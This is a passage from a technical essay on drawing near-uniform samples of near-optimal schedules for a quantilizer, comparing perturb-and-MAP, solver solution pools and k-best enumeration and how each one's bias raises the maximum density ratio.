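UniGen's upper limit on M also holds for these instances, because the proof doesn't depend on how the solutions are arranged. But if El Alaoui and Gamarnik are right, the SAT solver will take too long on them.

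### How much of this applies to real schedules

The theorems concern random instances as n grows without limit. The perceptron is also unusually dense, since every constraint involves every variable. In sparse problems such as random k-SAT, Gong and Li note that some variables appear in no constraint at all, so every cluster contains exponentially many solutions. Real schedules often have similar freedom, for example when two jobs with plenty of spare time can swap places.

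Splitting jobs evenly between two identical machines is an example of the number partitioning problem. For random job lengths, the near-optimal splits are isolated when the permitted imbalance is exponentially small, but a planner who tolerates an imbalance of a few minutes is usually far from that regime.

Streeter and Smith (2011), in *How the Landscape of Random Job Shop Scheduling Instances Depends*, directly measured the arrangement of good schedules. In a job shop, every job visits every machine once, in its own fixed sequence, and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. The distance between two schedules is the number of pairs of operations on the same machine that run in a different order in the two schedules.

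On ft10, a well-known instance with ten jobs and ten machines, there are 450 such pairs. About 360 of them run in the same order in every schedule within 0.5% of the optimum, so no two of those schedules differ on more than about 90 pairs. Streeter and Smith established this exactly by solving the instance once, then again for each pair with its order reversed, to see whether the best score stayed within 0.5% of the optimum. A planner with a fast exact solver could run the same check.

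On random instances, the ratio of jobs to machines affected how widely good schedules were spread more than instance size did. Good schedules lay in one small region when the numbers of jobs and machines were equal, but even the optimal schedules were widely scattered when there were three times as many jobs as machines. Streeter and Smith describe the landscape in that case as many separate valleys. A chain that starts from a solver's answer is therefore more likely to miss large parts of the near-optimal set when jobs outnumber machines.

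Sampling is easy in two extreme cases. Streeter and Smith prove that if the number of jobs or machines stays fixed while the other grows, a randomly generated schedule is almost certainly near-optimal. When q is close to 1, rejection sampling takes few attempts, but the quantilizer also applies little optimization pressure.

None of these measurements establishes an overlap gap. Streeter and Smith report average distances, which don't show whether some distances never occur. They also took the first schedule within the margin from each run of simulated annealing, so the sample isn't uniform. The largest random instances had 64 operations, too few to show how the distances change with instance size.

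For the travelling salesman problem, the evidence suggests that there is no overlap gap. Streeter and Smith cite a study in which better local optima tended to lie closer to the other local optima and to the best tour in the sample. They also cite Marc Mézard and Giorgio Parisi's calculation that, for random instances, the expected overlap between two tours from the Gibbs distribution approaches 100% as the temperature falls. Neither result shows that small changes connect the good tours, which a Markov chain would need in order to sample them.

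## Sampling by randomly perturbing the objective

In perturb-and-MAP, the planner adds new random noise to the objective for each draw, solves the altered problem to optimality, and returns the solution. A Markov chain can get stuck in one group of good schedules, but this solver starts afresh for every draw, so it doesn't have to travel between groups. MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", the statistical term for the most probable solution, which under a Gibbs distribution is the one with the best objective.

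Papandreou and Yuille (2011), in *Perturb-and-MAP Random Fields*, introduced the method for labelling images, a task with fast solvers but slow Markov chains. Adding independent noise to every complete solution gives exact Gibbs samples but takes too long. Adding noise to individual coefficients instead is fast, but the resulting samples are biased.

### Independent noise on every solution

Let f(x) be the objective value of solution x, and let G(x) = −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each x. Then G(x) has a Gumbel distribution, and the solution that minimizes βf(x) − G(x) is an exact draw from the Gibbs distribution. *Local Perturb-and-MAP for Structured Prediction* (2016) traces this fact, called the Gumbel-max trick, to work by McFadden and Yellott in the 1970s.

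To prove it, imagine that each solution has an alarm that goes off at time T(x) = (−ln u) × exp(βf(x)). Since ln T(x) = βf(x) − G(x), the solution that minimizes the noisy objective is the one whose alarm goes off first. The probability that −ln u exceeds t is exp(−t), so the probability that T(x) exceeds t is exp(−r(x)t), where r(x) = exp(−βf(x)). Each alarm therefore goes off at a constant rate r(x). If R is the sum of all the rates, the probability that x goes first is

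∫₀^∞ r(x) exp(−Rt) dt = r(x)/R,

which is its Gibbs probability. With β = 1, the alarm for 1234 has a rate of exp(−20) and the alarm for 2134 has a rate of exp(−21), so 1234 wins about 2.7 times as often.

Hazan, Orabona and colleagues (2016) point out in *High Dimensional Inference with Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations* that the method is hard to use because it needs one noise value per solution. Twenty jobs have 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, and generating a value for each at a billion per second would take 77 years. The noise also destroys the structure that lets a solver rule out many orders at once. A planner who could list every order wouldn't need the method, because they could sample from the list directly.

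### Generating the noise only where the solver needs it

*Exact Sampling with Integer Linear Programs and Random Perturbations* (Kim, Sabharwal and Ermon, 2016) partly avoids this problem. Its program, GumbelMIP, adapts an idea from *A∗ Sampling* to the commercial solver CPLEX. The largest of many independent Gumbel values follows a shifted Gumbel distribution, so GumbelMIP can draw the maximum for a whole set of solutions without drawing the other values.

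GumbelMIP first draws the largest noise value for the full set of solutions and picks at random which solution has it. Whenever the solver splits a set in two, the half containing that solution keeps the value, and the solver draws a new maximum, no larger than the old one, for the other half. It discards a subset if the subset's best possible objective, combined with its largest noise value, can't beat the best solution found so far. If the search finishes, the solution it returns is an exact sample.

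The running time is exponential in the worst case. GumbelMIP drew exact samples from models with up to 60 variables in which every pair of variables interacts, while other exact methods ran out of memory above 35 variables.

For a quantilizer with a uniform base, the planner could set β = 0 and add the score limit as a constraint. Every near-optimal solution would then have the same chance of being selected. Kim and colleagues tested only models without such constraints, and a tight limit might force the solver to search many parts of the solution space that contain no near-optimal solution.

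Stopping the search early also introduces bias. The answer is still correct if the solver has found the winner but not yet proved it optimal, so the total variation distance from an exact draw is at most the probability that the solver stops before finding the winner. In one test, CPLEX found the winner quickly and spent most of its time on the proof, so this distance may often be small. But the wrong answers could all be the same easily found schedule, which would make the maximum density ratio M very large.

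### Noise on the job lengths

Papandreou and Yuille's practical version adds noise only to individual coefficients. The altered problem has the same structure as the original, so the same solver usually works on it.

In the four-job example, suppose the planner adds independent noise, uniform between −0.9 and +0.9 hours, to each job's length and sorts the jobs by their noisy lengths. Jobs 1 and 3 can't swap, because job 1's noisy length is at most 1.9 hours and job 3's is at least 2.1. The same applies to any two jobs whose true lengths differ by 2 hours or more, so only jobs with neighbouring lengths can swap, and no job can take part in two swaps. The result is always one of the five near-optimal orders.

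Jobs 1 and 2 swap if the noise on job 1 exceeds the noise on job 2 by more than an hour. On a plot of the two noise values, all the possibilities form a square with sides of 1.8, and the swaps form a corner triangle with two sides of 0.8. The probability of a swap is thus (0.8²/2)/1.8² = 8/81, or about 0.099. This gives:

- **1324:** 8/81 = 0.099, since a swap of jobs 2 and 3 rules out the others.
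- **2143:** (8/81)² = 0.010, since the swaps of jobs 1 and 2 and of jobs 3 and 4 are independent.
- **2134 and 1243:** 8/81 − (8/81)² = 0.089 each.
- **1234:** the remaining 0.713.

M is 0.713 × 5, or about 3.6, which adds 1.8 bits of optimization pressure. The factor in the cost guarantee rises from 4.8 to 17.1, and the dust spoils the job 71% of the time instead of 20%.

The bias grows with the number of jobs. For 20 jobs of 1 to 20 hours, the same noise can produce 10,946 orders, all of them near-optimal, but it returns the shortest-first order 10.8% of the time. M is therefore at least about 1,190, or 10 bits. The true M is far higher, because the noise cannot produce most near-optimal orders.

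More noise would spread out the draws, but some would then fall outside the near-optimal set. With four jobs, the original guarantee would hold again once no order had a probability above 1/5, but the average total completion time would still be worse than the quantilizer's 21 hours.

### Why some solutions win more often

With a linear objective, each solution is a list of numbers, and its score is the sum of each number times its coefficient. For job orders, the coefficients are the job lengths, and the order 1234 is the list 4, 3, 2, 1, because the first job's length counts four times in the total.

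A solution's normal cone is the set of coefficient vectors for which that solution is best. It is a cone because multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number doesn't change which solution is best. The probability that perturb-and-MAP returns a solution is the probability that the noisy coefficients fall in that solution's cone, which depends on the cone's width and its distance from the true coefficients.

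Without a score limit, the 24 job orders have equally wide cones, one for each ranking of the four lengths. The sampler returns the order 1234 most of the time because the true lengths lie inside its cone and small noise usually leaves them there.

The widths matter more if the planner replaces the objective altogether. Suppose they require a true total of at most 22 hours, replace the job lengths with four independent normal random numbers with mean zero, and minimize the resulting total. The planner then gets 1234 only if the four numbers are in increasing order, because otherwise a permitted swap improves the total, so its probability is 1/24. The other four permitted orders share the directions that belonged to the 19 excluded orders, and 1324 has the widest cone, with 35% of all directions.

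Solutions that aren't corners never appear. Suppose a depot can rent up to two extra vehicles, each a van or a lorry. There are six possible choices, including renting none. If the objective has one random coefficient per van and one per lorry, the solver always picks no vehicles, two vans or two lorries. It never picks a single van, since if one van improves the score, two improve it more. One van and one lorry score halfway between two vans and two lorries, so this choice can't beat both. If the two coefficients are independent and symmetric around zero, the solver picks no vehicles with probability 1/4 and each matching pair with probability 3/8, so M is 2.25. This problem doesn't arise when every variable is a yes-or-no choice with its own coefficient, because every solution is then a corner.

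### Correcting the bias

Rejection sampling could in principle remove the bias, but it needs the probability of each draw. Papandreou and Yuille note that computing the size of a cone is intractable in general.

An approximate correction may still help. In the job example, noise on the lengths gives nearly the same probabilities as a Gibbs distribution in which each extra hour makes an order eight times less likely. The planner can therefore keep 1234 with probability 1/64, an order that scores 21 with probability 1/8, and 2143 always:

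| Order | Noise on lengths | Noise, then rejection | Random objective with score limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 0.713 | 0.201 | 0.042 |
| 1324 | 0.099 | 0.222 | 0.346 |
| 2134 and 1243, each | 0.089 | 0.200 | 0.185 |
| 2143 | 0.010 | 0.176 | 0.242 |
| M | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The correction lowers M from 3.6 to 1.1 but keeps only 5.6% of the draws. For four jobs, plain shuffling is better, since it keeps 21% and is exact. The noisy solver might be better for larger problems, where shuffling almost never produces a near-optimal order, but the Gibbs approximation may also be worse there.

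### How errors multiply

Adding Gumbel noise to the coefficients gives exact Gibbs samples when the decisions don't affect each other. For example, if each shop on a street could have its delivery in the morning or the afternoon regardless of the other shops' times, Gumbel noise on each option would give each shop's delivery time the correct probability, and therefore each complete plan the correct probability.

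This fails when choices interact. Suppose two shops share a loading bay and can't both have mornings, and the planner wants to draw uniformly from the three permitted plans. Each shop's preference for the morning is random and symmetric around zero. The solver gives both shops afternoons if both preferences are negative, which has probability 1/4. The other two plans have probability 3/8 each, so M is only 9/8. But with 20 separate pairs of shops, the ratios multiply, and M becomes (9/8)^20, or about 10.5. Each shop still gets a morning 37.5% of the time instead of 33.3%, so checking the shops one by one would show only a small error.

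There is also a general reason to doubt that adding noise only to single variables can always give exact samples. In some models of yes-or-no variables, solutions score higher when related pairs have equal values. Fast algorithms find the optimum of these models even after such noise is added. If the noise always gave exact samples, sampling from the models' Gibbs distributions would therefore be easy too, but researchers believe it is hard.

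*On the Partition Function and Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations* (Hazan and Jaakkola, 2012) shows that if independent, mean-zero Gumbel noise is added for each value of each variable, the average maximum of −βf(x) plus the noise is at least ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−βf(x)) over all solutions. *Marginal Weighted Maximum Log-likelihood for Efficient Learning of Perturb-and-Map models* (2018) notes that this average equals ln Z when the objective is a sum of separate terms, one per variable. The result bounds the total weight of the solutions but does not bound the probability of any particular solution.

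*On Sampling from the Gibbs Distribution with Random Maximum A-Posteriori Perturbations* (Hazan, Maji and Jaakkola, 2013) uses the bound to build an exact sampler. The sampler fixes one decision at a time, choosing each option in proportion to an upper bound on the total weight of its completions. The options' bounds never sum to more than the bound for the whole set of remaining solutions. If they sum to less, the sampler restarts with probability equal to the shortfall as a fraction of the whole set's bound. The intermediate bounds cancel when the choice probabilities are multiplied, so accepted solutions follow the Gibbs distribution exactly.

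The sampler accepts with probability Z divided by the first bound. For one pair of shops, this is 3/(2√e), or 91%. It is 15% for 20 pairs and about one in 160 million for 200 pairs. Each bound is also an average over random noise, so the planner has to estimate it from many solver runs, and the draws are only as accurate as those estimates.

Hazan, Maji and Jaakkola also bound the error of a version without restarts, for problems whose interactions form no loops. This version makes many copies of each variable and averages the noise over them. For the 40 shops along a street, by their formula, this takes about 210 million copies per shop to get the probabilities for two neighbouring shops within roughly 10%, with 90% confidence. The bound has little practical use here, because dynamic programming samples such problems exactly with a tiny table.

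### Comparisons with exact samples

Papandreou and Yuille compared a million draws with exact Gibbs probabilities on a grid of nine yes-or-no variables, which has 512 solutions. The two distributions looked similar, but some solutions ranked differently in each. With noise that takes little compute to generate, a worse solution can be more likely than a better one.

On larger grids, Hazan, Maji and Jaakkola found that adding noise to single variables approximated the Gibbs distribution well and ran orders of magnitude faster than Markov chains. It did about as well as adding noise to pairs of variables, which their theory doesn't explain. But on grids of 64 variables, Kim and colleagues compared each variable's frequency in the samples with its true frequency and found that the samples "can be quite inaccurate".

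Both larger studies measured the probabilities of single variables. The pairs of shops show that these probabilities can be nearly right while M is large, so neither study establishes that the method is safe for a quantilizer. The image-labelling results also may not carry over to scheduling. *Perturb-and-max-product* (2021) points out that earlier applications were limited to models where a solver could find the optimum exactly or a relaxation gave accurate results. On a hard scheduling problem, a solver that stops early would add its own bias.

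### Random objectives for integer programs

In *MPMMine*, Stachowiak and Pawlak (2026) used random objectives to sample solutions to 20 planning problems, including bus driver scheduling and vessel loading. They wanted to test programs that infer a problem's constraints from examples, so they sampled from the whole feasible set and ignored the original objective.

Stachowiak and Pawlak gave the commercial solver Gurobi a random objective and recorded the solutions it found during the search as well as the final one. For problems with whole-number variables, they drew a new objective after every 50 distinct solutions. Recording intermediate solutions can capture ones that aren't corners, but their probabilities then depend on the solver's search path as well as on the cones. For linear programs, the method yielded only corners, so they added random weighted averages of the corners. This fix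 doesn't work for job orders, because an average of two orders is usually not an order.

They then tested one instance of each problem, comparing 5,000 sampled solutions with a reference set of up to 100,000 feasible ones. The test uses the distances within and between the two sets to detect a difference in distribution. It rejected uniformity for 10 of the 20 instances, at a significance level of 0.001 after correcting for multiple tests. Stachowiak and Pawlak attribute the rejections to numerical errors and conclude that the samples are approximately uniform, because an index of agreement ranged from 0.91 to 1, where 1 is best.

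I doubt that this is strong enough evidence for a quantilizer. Seven of the ten rejections were for discrete problems, where rounding should matter less. The samples also contained no repeats, which makes a biased method look closer to uniform when the set of solutions is small. In one instance that passed, the sample contained 10,000 of the 17,792 solutions.

The index can also be high when M is large. For the problem of finding binary sequences with low autocorrelation, Stachowiak and Pawlak saved the 10,000 best solutions instead of sampling. The tested instance had at least 100,000 solutions, so a uniform draw from the saved list has an M of at least 10. The index was 0.995, even though the test rejected uniformity.

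## Solution pools in mixed-integer programming solvers

A planner can ask a solver for a list of good solutions, called a solution pool, and pick one uniformly at random, instead of altering the objective for each draw. If the pool holds every near-optimal solution exactly once, the draw is uniform over them and the maximum density ratio M is 1. If it holds only n of the K near-optimal solutions, each listed solution has probability 1/n instead of 1/K, so M is K/n. The planner usually doesn't know K, so a pool is safe to use only if the solver can show that it includes every near-optimal solution.

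### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer programs have a linear objective, linear constraints and at least one variable that must be a whole number. Branch and bound starts by solving the linear relaxation, the same problem without the whole-number requirement. This is fast, and it gives a bound, because no permitted solution can score better than the relaxation's optimum. If the relaxed solution is to rent 2.6 vans, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most two vans and another with at least three, then treats each branch in the same way. The subproblems, called nodes, form a tree. The solver prunes, or discards, a node when its bound is no better than the best solution found so far.

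In the four-job example, suppose the solver branches on which job goes first and its bounds are exact. The bounds for the four branches are 20, 21, 23 and 26 hours. After finding 1234, which scores 20, the solver prunes the other three branches. The pruned branch that starts with the 2-hour job contains the near-optimal orders 2134 and 2143.

To keep all five near-optimal orders, the solver must make two changes. It must prune a node only when the bound exceeds 22, and it must keep splitting the branch where it found 1234, because that branch also contains 1324 and 1243.

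### Pools of incidental solutions

An ordinary search finds some suboptimal solutions along the way, and the solver can save them with almost no extra computation. *Solution Pool*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used commercial solver Gurobi, warns that these solutions depend on the exact path of the search. A second run with different settings may find other solutions, or only a single optimal one. By default, Gurobi typically keeps only solutions that improve on the best one found so far.

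Suppose the solver finds 2143, then 2134, then 1234. A uniform draw from this pool returns each order with probability 1/3 and never returns 1324 or 1243. M is 5/3, which adds 0.7 bits of optimization pressure and raises the factor in the cost guarantee from 4.8 to 8. The probability that the dust spoils the job rises from 1/5 to 1/3.

Solving the problem again with a new random seed before each draw might produce the missing orders, but it wouldn't lower M. Every pool would still contain the optimum, 1234, so a draw from a pool of three would return it a third of the time.

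With 20 jobs, drawing from a pool of ten orders makes each of them 2.4 × 10^17 times as likely as a random shuffle does. That is 57.8 bits of pressure, only 3.3 bits less than always returning the optimum.

### The one-tree algorithm

Emilie Danna, Mary Fenelon, Zonghao Gu and Roland Wunderling published a more systematic method in 2007. Their one-tree algorithm finds a chosen number of solutions within a chosen percentage of the optimum, in two phases:

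1. The solver runs branch and bound to find the optimum, but stores the nodes it would normally throw away. These include nodes with bounds that are too poor to beat the best solution, and nodes where the relaxation gave whole numbers.
2. It reopens the stored nodes and discards those whose bound lies outside the margin. Whenever a node's relaxation gives a new whole-number solution, the solver adds it to the list. It then splits the node on any variable that can still take more than one value, even if the relaxation already gave that variable a whole number.

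The second phase ends when the list is long enough or no nodes remain. In the job example, it would reopen the branch where the 2-hour job goes first, because its bound is 21, and discard the branches with bounds of 23 and 26. If it ran until no nodes remained, it would list all five orders.

Danna and her co-authors tested the algorithm on 57 MIPLIB problems, each of which a solver could finish within half an hour. They asked for ten solutions within 1% of the optimum. They compared it with a sequential method, which adds a constraint to exclude each solution it finds and then solves the problem again. The one-tree algorithm was often faster. For some problems, they also proved how many solutions lie within the margin. The problem pk1 has one, egout has two, enigma has three and lseu has five.

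*Comparing Algorithms for Generating Multiple Solutions for Mixed Integer Programming Problems* (van der Leeden, 2022) repeated the test with one extra problem and a 15-minute limit, and found the opposite result. The new one-tree program completed the first phase on only eight problems and ran out of memory on seven, while the sequential program found ten solutions on 52 of the 58. But the new one-tree program was about 2,000 times slower than the original on average, which van der Leeden attributes mainly to how it was written. The test is therefore little evidence of which algorithm is better.

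The flugpl instance shows how a solver can wrongly report that a list of solutions is complete. The sequential program's constraints excluded combinations of yes-or-no variables, and flugpl has none. After finding one solution, the program reported that there were no others, although Danna and her co-authors had proved that more exist.

A pool of ten solutions can be a tiny part of the near-optimal set. Ahanor, Medal and Trapp (2022), in *DIVERSITREE*, note that about half the problems in a later study by Danna and David Woodruff had more than 10,000 near-optimal solutions. On those problems, a pool of ten would make M greater than 1,000 and add at least about 10 bits of pressure.

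### What each setting promises

Commercial solvers offer several levels of effort. The settings below come from Gurobi's manual, IBM's *solution pool intensity* (for the CPLEX solver), and a FICO example program for the Xpress solver. CPLEX's "populate" procedure uses the one-tree algorithm.

| Solver | Setting | What the planner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | PoolSearchMode 0 | Incidental solutions |
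| Gurobi | PoolSearchMode 1 | More solutions, with no guarantee of quality |
| Gurobi | PoolSearchMode 2 | The n best solutions |
| CPLEX | Populate, intensity 1 to 3 | More solutions, with increasing effort |
| CPLEX | Populate, intensity 4 | All "practical" solutions, with some limitations |
| Xpress | "collect" | Incidental solutions |
| Xpress | "extended" | More solutions, from nodes the solver would normally prune |
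| Xpress | "n-best" | The n best solutions |

A planner who wants all the near-optimal solutions needs one of the exhaustive settings and a high enough limit on the number of solutions. They could choose mode 2 in Gurobi, with a pool gap of 10% and a limit of 1,000 solutions. For the four jobs, the solver should return five orders and the status "optimal", which shows that no others lie within the gap. If it returned exactly 1,000 solutions, the planner would have to raise the limit and solve again, because there might be more. According to Gurobi, setting the gap in advance is usually much faster than asking for more solutions and discarding the worse ones.

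A pool of the n best solutions can also include only some of the solutions in a tie. With a limit of three, Gurobi would return 1234 and two of the three orders that score 21. Under Carey's arbitrary ranking of ties, a uniform draw from this pool is an exact quantilizer, but with q = 3/24 instead of the 5/24 the planner wanted. Its factor in the cost guarantee is therefore 8.

If Gurobi runs out of time in mode 2, part of the list may still be complete. The solver reports a lower bound on the scores of the solutions it hasn't found. In one of the manual's examples, this bound is 200 and the pool contains four solutions that score 180 or less, followed by one that scores 220, so the first four are certainly the best four. The planner can draw uniformly from those four, provided they calculate q for this smaller set.

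CPLEX has separate limits on how many solutions it generates and how many it keeps. Reaching the generation limit stops the populate procedure, so IBM advises raising it for a full enumeration. Reaching the storage limit doesn't stop the search, as IBM's *maximum number of solutions kept in solution pool* explains, but CPLEX then has to drop solutions. To list every optimal solution, IBM recommends a pool gap of 0, intensity 4 and a limit of 2.1 billion generated solutions. Storing that many solutions would take 105 GB even if each had only 400 yes-or-no variables and the solver used one bit per variable.

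The lower intensities give no such assurance. AIMMS's *Use Alternative MIP Solutions with CPLEX Solution Pool* reports tests showing that CPLEX can leave out solutions better than some it returns. CPLEX can also keep a poor solution found before the optimum, even if that solution falls outside the final gap. Planners should therefore check the scores in the pool before drawing from it.

Small numerical tolerances can also exclude solutions. FICO's program restricts the solver to solutions at least 0.000001 better than the limit, so with a margin of 10% it could miss 2143, whose score of 22 is exactly at the limit. A margin of 10.1% would include 2143 without admitting anything worse, because the next possible score is 23.

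### Shortcuts that remove good solutions

Solvers simplify a problem before and during the search, and some of these simplifications are suitable only when the user wants a single optimum. A dual reduction can remove feasible solutions as long as at least one optimal solution remains. For the four jobs, a solver might fix the 1-hour job in first place because some optimal order starts with the shortest job. The solver can still find an optimum, but it has removed 2134 and 2143. A search that then lists every remaining order within the margin finds only three, and M is 5/3 again.

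Similarly, if two machines are identical, the solver's symmetry handling may skip schedules that differ only by swapping the machines. This may help a planner who wants one copy of each schedule, but the solver isn't guaranteed to leave exactly one, so an explicit constraint in the model is safer.

Each solver deals with these shortcuts differently:

- **Gurobi** may remove solutions through dual reductions and symmetry handling in modes 0 and 1, but searches the whole feasible set in mode 2. A planner who switches to mode 2 after an ordinary run has to reset the model first, or the removed solutions stay missing.
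- **Xpress** needs dual reductions switched off for a full enumeration. FICO's program does this in its "n-best" mode but not in "extended". In "n-best" mode, it also forces the solver to branch on every whole-number variable.
- **SCIP**, a solver that can count solutions, switches off dual reductions automatically when counting. The user should also switch off restarts, which can make the count wrong. SCIP's predefined counting settings take care of this.

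Ordinary cutting planes can stay on because these extra constraints remove fractional solutions of the relaxation without removing any whole-number solution. But a constraint that requires the score to beat the best solution so far would leave only the optimum in the pool.

Most users let a solver stop once its best solution is provably within a small tolerance of the optimum. In Gurobi's mode 2, the same tolerance lets the solver treat the list as complete while slightly better solutions are still missing, so Gurobi recommends setting it to 0.

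### Counting whole branches at once

A solver can count solutions without visiting each one. Achterberg, Heinz and Koch developed a method called branch-and-count, which looks for unrestricted subtrees, or branches in which every combination of the remaining choices is feasible. Suppose a van has room for all 20 optional parcels left to consider, and any selection of them would stay within the score limit. The solver can then add 2^20, or 1,048,576, to the count without splitting the branch further.

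SCIP implements this method. To count near-optimal solutions, the planner first finds the optimum, then removes the objective and adds the score limit as a constraint. SCIP treats each solution it finds as infeasible, so that its score can't be used to prune others. The final status is therefore "infeasible" even if SCIP has counted millions of solutions. SCIP may exceed a limit the planner sets on the count, because one subtree can contain many solutions.

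By default, SCIP only counts solutions, but it can store them and write them to a file. A program that followed the count could, like SPUR, keep one random solution and sometimes replace it as the count grows, which would give a uniform sample without storing every solution. When the replacement comes from an unrestricted subtree, the program can toss a coin for each free binary variable.

The time savings are probably smaller when the problem is to order jobs. If the model has a yes-or-no variable for each pair of job and position, the remaining variables cannot be set freely, because every position must hold exactly one job.

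### One solution or many?

Many schedules include continuous variables, such as starting times. If a job can start at any moment between 9:00 and 9:10, one sequence of jobs corresponds to infinitely many schedules. Solvers avoid filling the pool with them by comparing mainly the whole-number variables:

- **Gurobi** discards a solution if its whole-number variables match those of a solution already in the pool. The comparison takes place after the solver has simplified the problem, and includes continuous variables only if they appear in certain special constraints.
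- **CPLEX** returns only one solution for each combination of whole-number values, according to a reply from 2010 in *Generating solution pool for MILP*, a thread on IBM's user forum.
- **FICO's program** compares the whole-number variables and keeps the version with the better score.
- **SCIP** counts a combination of whole-number values once if some choice of the continuous variables makes it feasible.

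A uniform draw from a complete pool is then uniform over sequences of jobs, but the solver chooses the starting times. If a hidden harm depends on the starting time, for example because a loading bay is crowded at 9:00, the draw gives no protection against it. The planner could pick the starting times at random in a separate step.

The opposite problem arises when a model has extra integer variables that don't affect the schedule. The same schedule can then appear in the pool several times under different encodings, as with identical machines. Removing the copies restores uniformity, as long as they haven't displaced other schedules from the pool.

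### How a truncated pool becomes biased

When the near-optimal set is too large to list, the contents of the pool depend on several features of the search:

- **Heuristics.** Solvers use quick methods to find good solutions early, and many of these methods search close to solutions they already have. The pool may therefore contain many variants of one schedule.
- **Search order.** A solver that finishes one branch before starting the next finds solutions with the same early decisions together. If it starts with the 1-hour job and stops after three orders, it returns 1234, 1243 and 1324. All three start with that job, compared with 60% of the near-optimal set and 25% of all orders.
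- **Replacement rules.** IBM's *solution pool replacement strategy* lists three options for a full pool, which are to drop the oldest solution, keep the best scores, or keep a diverse set. Suppose a pool has room for three orders and the solver finds 2143, 1324, 2134, 1243 and 1234 in that sequence. Dropping the oldest leaves 2134, 1243 and 1234. Keeping the best leaves 1234 and two of the orders that score 21. Keeping a diverse set might leave 1324 and 2143, which are the furthest apart, and one other.
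- **Stopping time.** A limit on time or on the number of solutions cuts off whatever the solver would have found later. On a shared computer, even the other programs running at the time can change the pool.

Ahanor and colleagues found that the rule for choosing the next node affects how varied the pool is, and they designed a rule to make it more varied. But a more varied pool doesn't make the draw fair. If a pool contains only three of the five orders, M is 5/3 whichever three they are, and a harm that occurs only with those three has a probability of 1 instead of 3/5.

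A planner who draws uniformly from a pool of n distinct near-optimal solutions can estimate M if they can estimate K, for instance with an approximate counter. They could also start a Markov chain from a random member of the pool rather than a single solution, which lowers the initial M from K to K/n. Getting M close to 1 still depends on how fast the chain mixes.

### Evidence on real pools

No published study seems to compare a solver's pool with a uniform sample of near-optimal solutions. The closest is *Finding Multiple Optimal Solutions to an Integer Linear Program by Random Perturbations* (2025), a preprint about optimal solutions only. It reports that Gurobi returns some optima far more often than others. On a problem of choosing target genes for cancer treatment, Gurobi's pool frequently missed many optima when the researchers asked for 50 to 100, and many of the solutions it returned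 differed from each other only in irrelevant variables.

The preprint states that Gurobi has no method for finding all optima, which conflicts with the manual's description of mode 2. The preprint's pool command sets only the number of solutions to keep, which doesn't change how the solver searches. The missing optima may therefore be a result of the default mode rather than a limit of Gurobi.

In the main experiments, on 20 problems from MIPLIB and on the gene problem, the researchers ran Gurobi repeatedly with different random seeds and took one solution per run instead of using the pool. They compared these solutions with those found by making small random changes to the objective. The random changes produced more distinct optima and a higher entropy, which measures how evenly the draws are spread. But entropy is an average, like KL divergence, so it can be high even when one solution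 is far too likely.

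## K-best lists and diverse solution sets

A k-best list contains k different solutions, and no solution outside it scores better than one inside. Apart from ties, the list depends only on the scores, whereas a solver's pool can also depend on the path of the search. A uniform draw from a k-best list is an exact quantilizer, though usually one that optimizes far harder than the planner intended. A list chosen for diversity has a different bias, which helps or harms depending on which solutions have the hidden cost.

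### Splitting off the best solution

The standard method needs only a way to find the best solution when some choices are fixed and others forbidden. Katta Murty devised it in 1968 for assignments and Eugene Lawler generalized it, as Eppstein (2014), in *K-Best Enumeration*, recounts. For the four jobs, it works like this:

1. Find the best order, 1234, which scores 20. Divide the other 23 orders by the first position where they differ from it. Eighteen don't start with job 1, four start with job 1 but not job 2 after it, and one starts with 12 but not job 3 after that.
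2. Find the best order in each part by choosing the shortest permitted job and then sorting the rest. The results are 2134, 1324 and 1243, which all score 21.
3. List one of them, say 2134, and split the rest of its part in the same way. The best orders in the new parts are 3124 and 2314, which score 23, and 2143, which scores 22.
4. List 1324. The rest of its part splits in two, and the best orders there, 1423 and 1342, both score 23. Then list 1243, which was alone in its part.
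5. List 2143. Every remaining part has a best score of 23, so the list is complete for a margin of 10%.

This took nine small optimizations. Listing k solutions that each consist of s choices takes at most about k × s such optimizations. Harold Gabow's 1977 version instead splits each part in two, using a choice on which its best and second-best solutions differ. Here 1234 and 2134 differ on whether job 1 goes first, so the first split separates the orders that start with job 1 from the rest.

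Jin Yen's algorithm applies Murty and Lawler's idea to routes. For each road on the shortest route, it keeps the route up to that road, forbids the road, and finds the shortest way to finish without visiting a junction twice. Finding the k shortest routes this way takes time of order kn(m + n log n) with n junctions and m roads.

Eppstein's own algorithm takes time of order m + n log n + k. It first finds the shortest path from every junction to the destination, then describes each route by its detours from those paths. A route's length is the shortest possible length plus the extra length of each detour, so the algorithm can rank combinations of detours without searching the network again. For 1,000 routes in a network with 10,000 junctions and 25,000 roads, the earlier formula gives about 1.6 trillion steps and Eppstein's gives about 160,000, ignoring constant factors.

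However, Eppstein's routes may revisit junctions, so a list for a road network can consist of one sensible route repeated with different loops around the block. Timetables don't have this problem, because no trip can return to an earlier time.

### Fast listing is not fair sampling

An algorithm lists solutions with polynomial delay if the time before the first solution, between consecutive solutions, and after the last one is polynomial in the size of the problem. Yen's algorithm and the method for job orders both have this property, though the whole list can still be long.

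With 20 jobs of 1 to 20 hours, roughly 10^14 orders lie within 10% of the optimum, by the usual approximation for Spearman's rank correlation. Listing them at a million per second would take about three years. Shuffling the jobs until an order qualifies takes about 24,000 attempts on average, and every qualifying order is equally likely to be the result.

For other problems, there is probably no fast sampling method even though listing has polynomial delay. Talwar replaces every road in a network with a long chain of paired roads, so that almost every route in the new network is a version of a longest original route. We could then use a uniform draw to decide whether some route visits every junction, which is NP-hard. Yen's algorithm would still list the routes one by one, but it would start with the shortest.

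### How a short list increases the pressure

With a uniform base distribution over N feasible solutions, a quantilizer with q = k/N picks each of the k best solutions with probability (1/N)/(k/N) = 1/k, which is the same as drawing uniformly from the k-best list. If the base isn't uniform, the planner can draw from the list in proportion to base probability, and q is the list's total base probability.

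A short list therefore keeps the cost guarantee, but for a smaller q. For the four jobs, k = 3 gives the same result as Gurobi's pool of three, with 3 bits of pressure instead of 2.26. Three orders tie at a score of 21, and the program's tie-breaking decides which two are on the list. If only 1243 is harmful, the risk is 1/3 when it is listed and 0 when it isn't. The planner can get the proportional rule's risk of 2/9 by listing all three tied orders and picking two of them at random before each draw.

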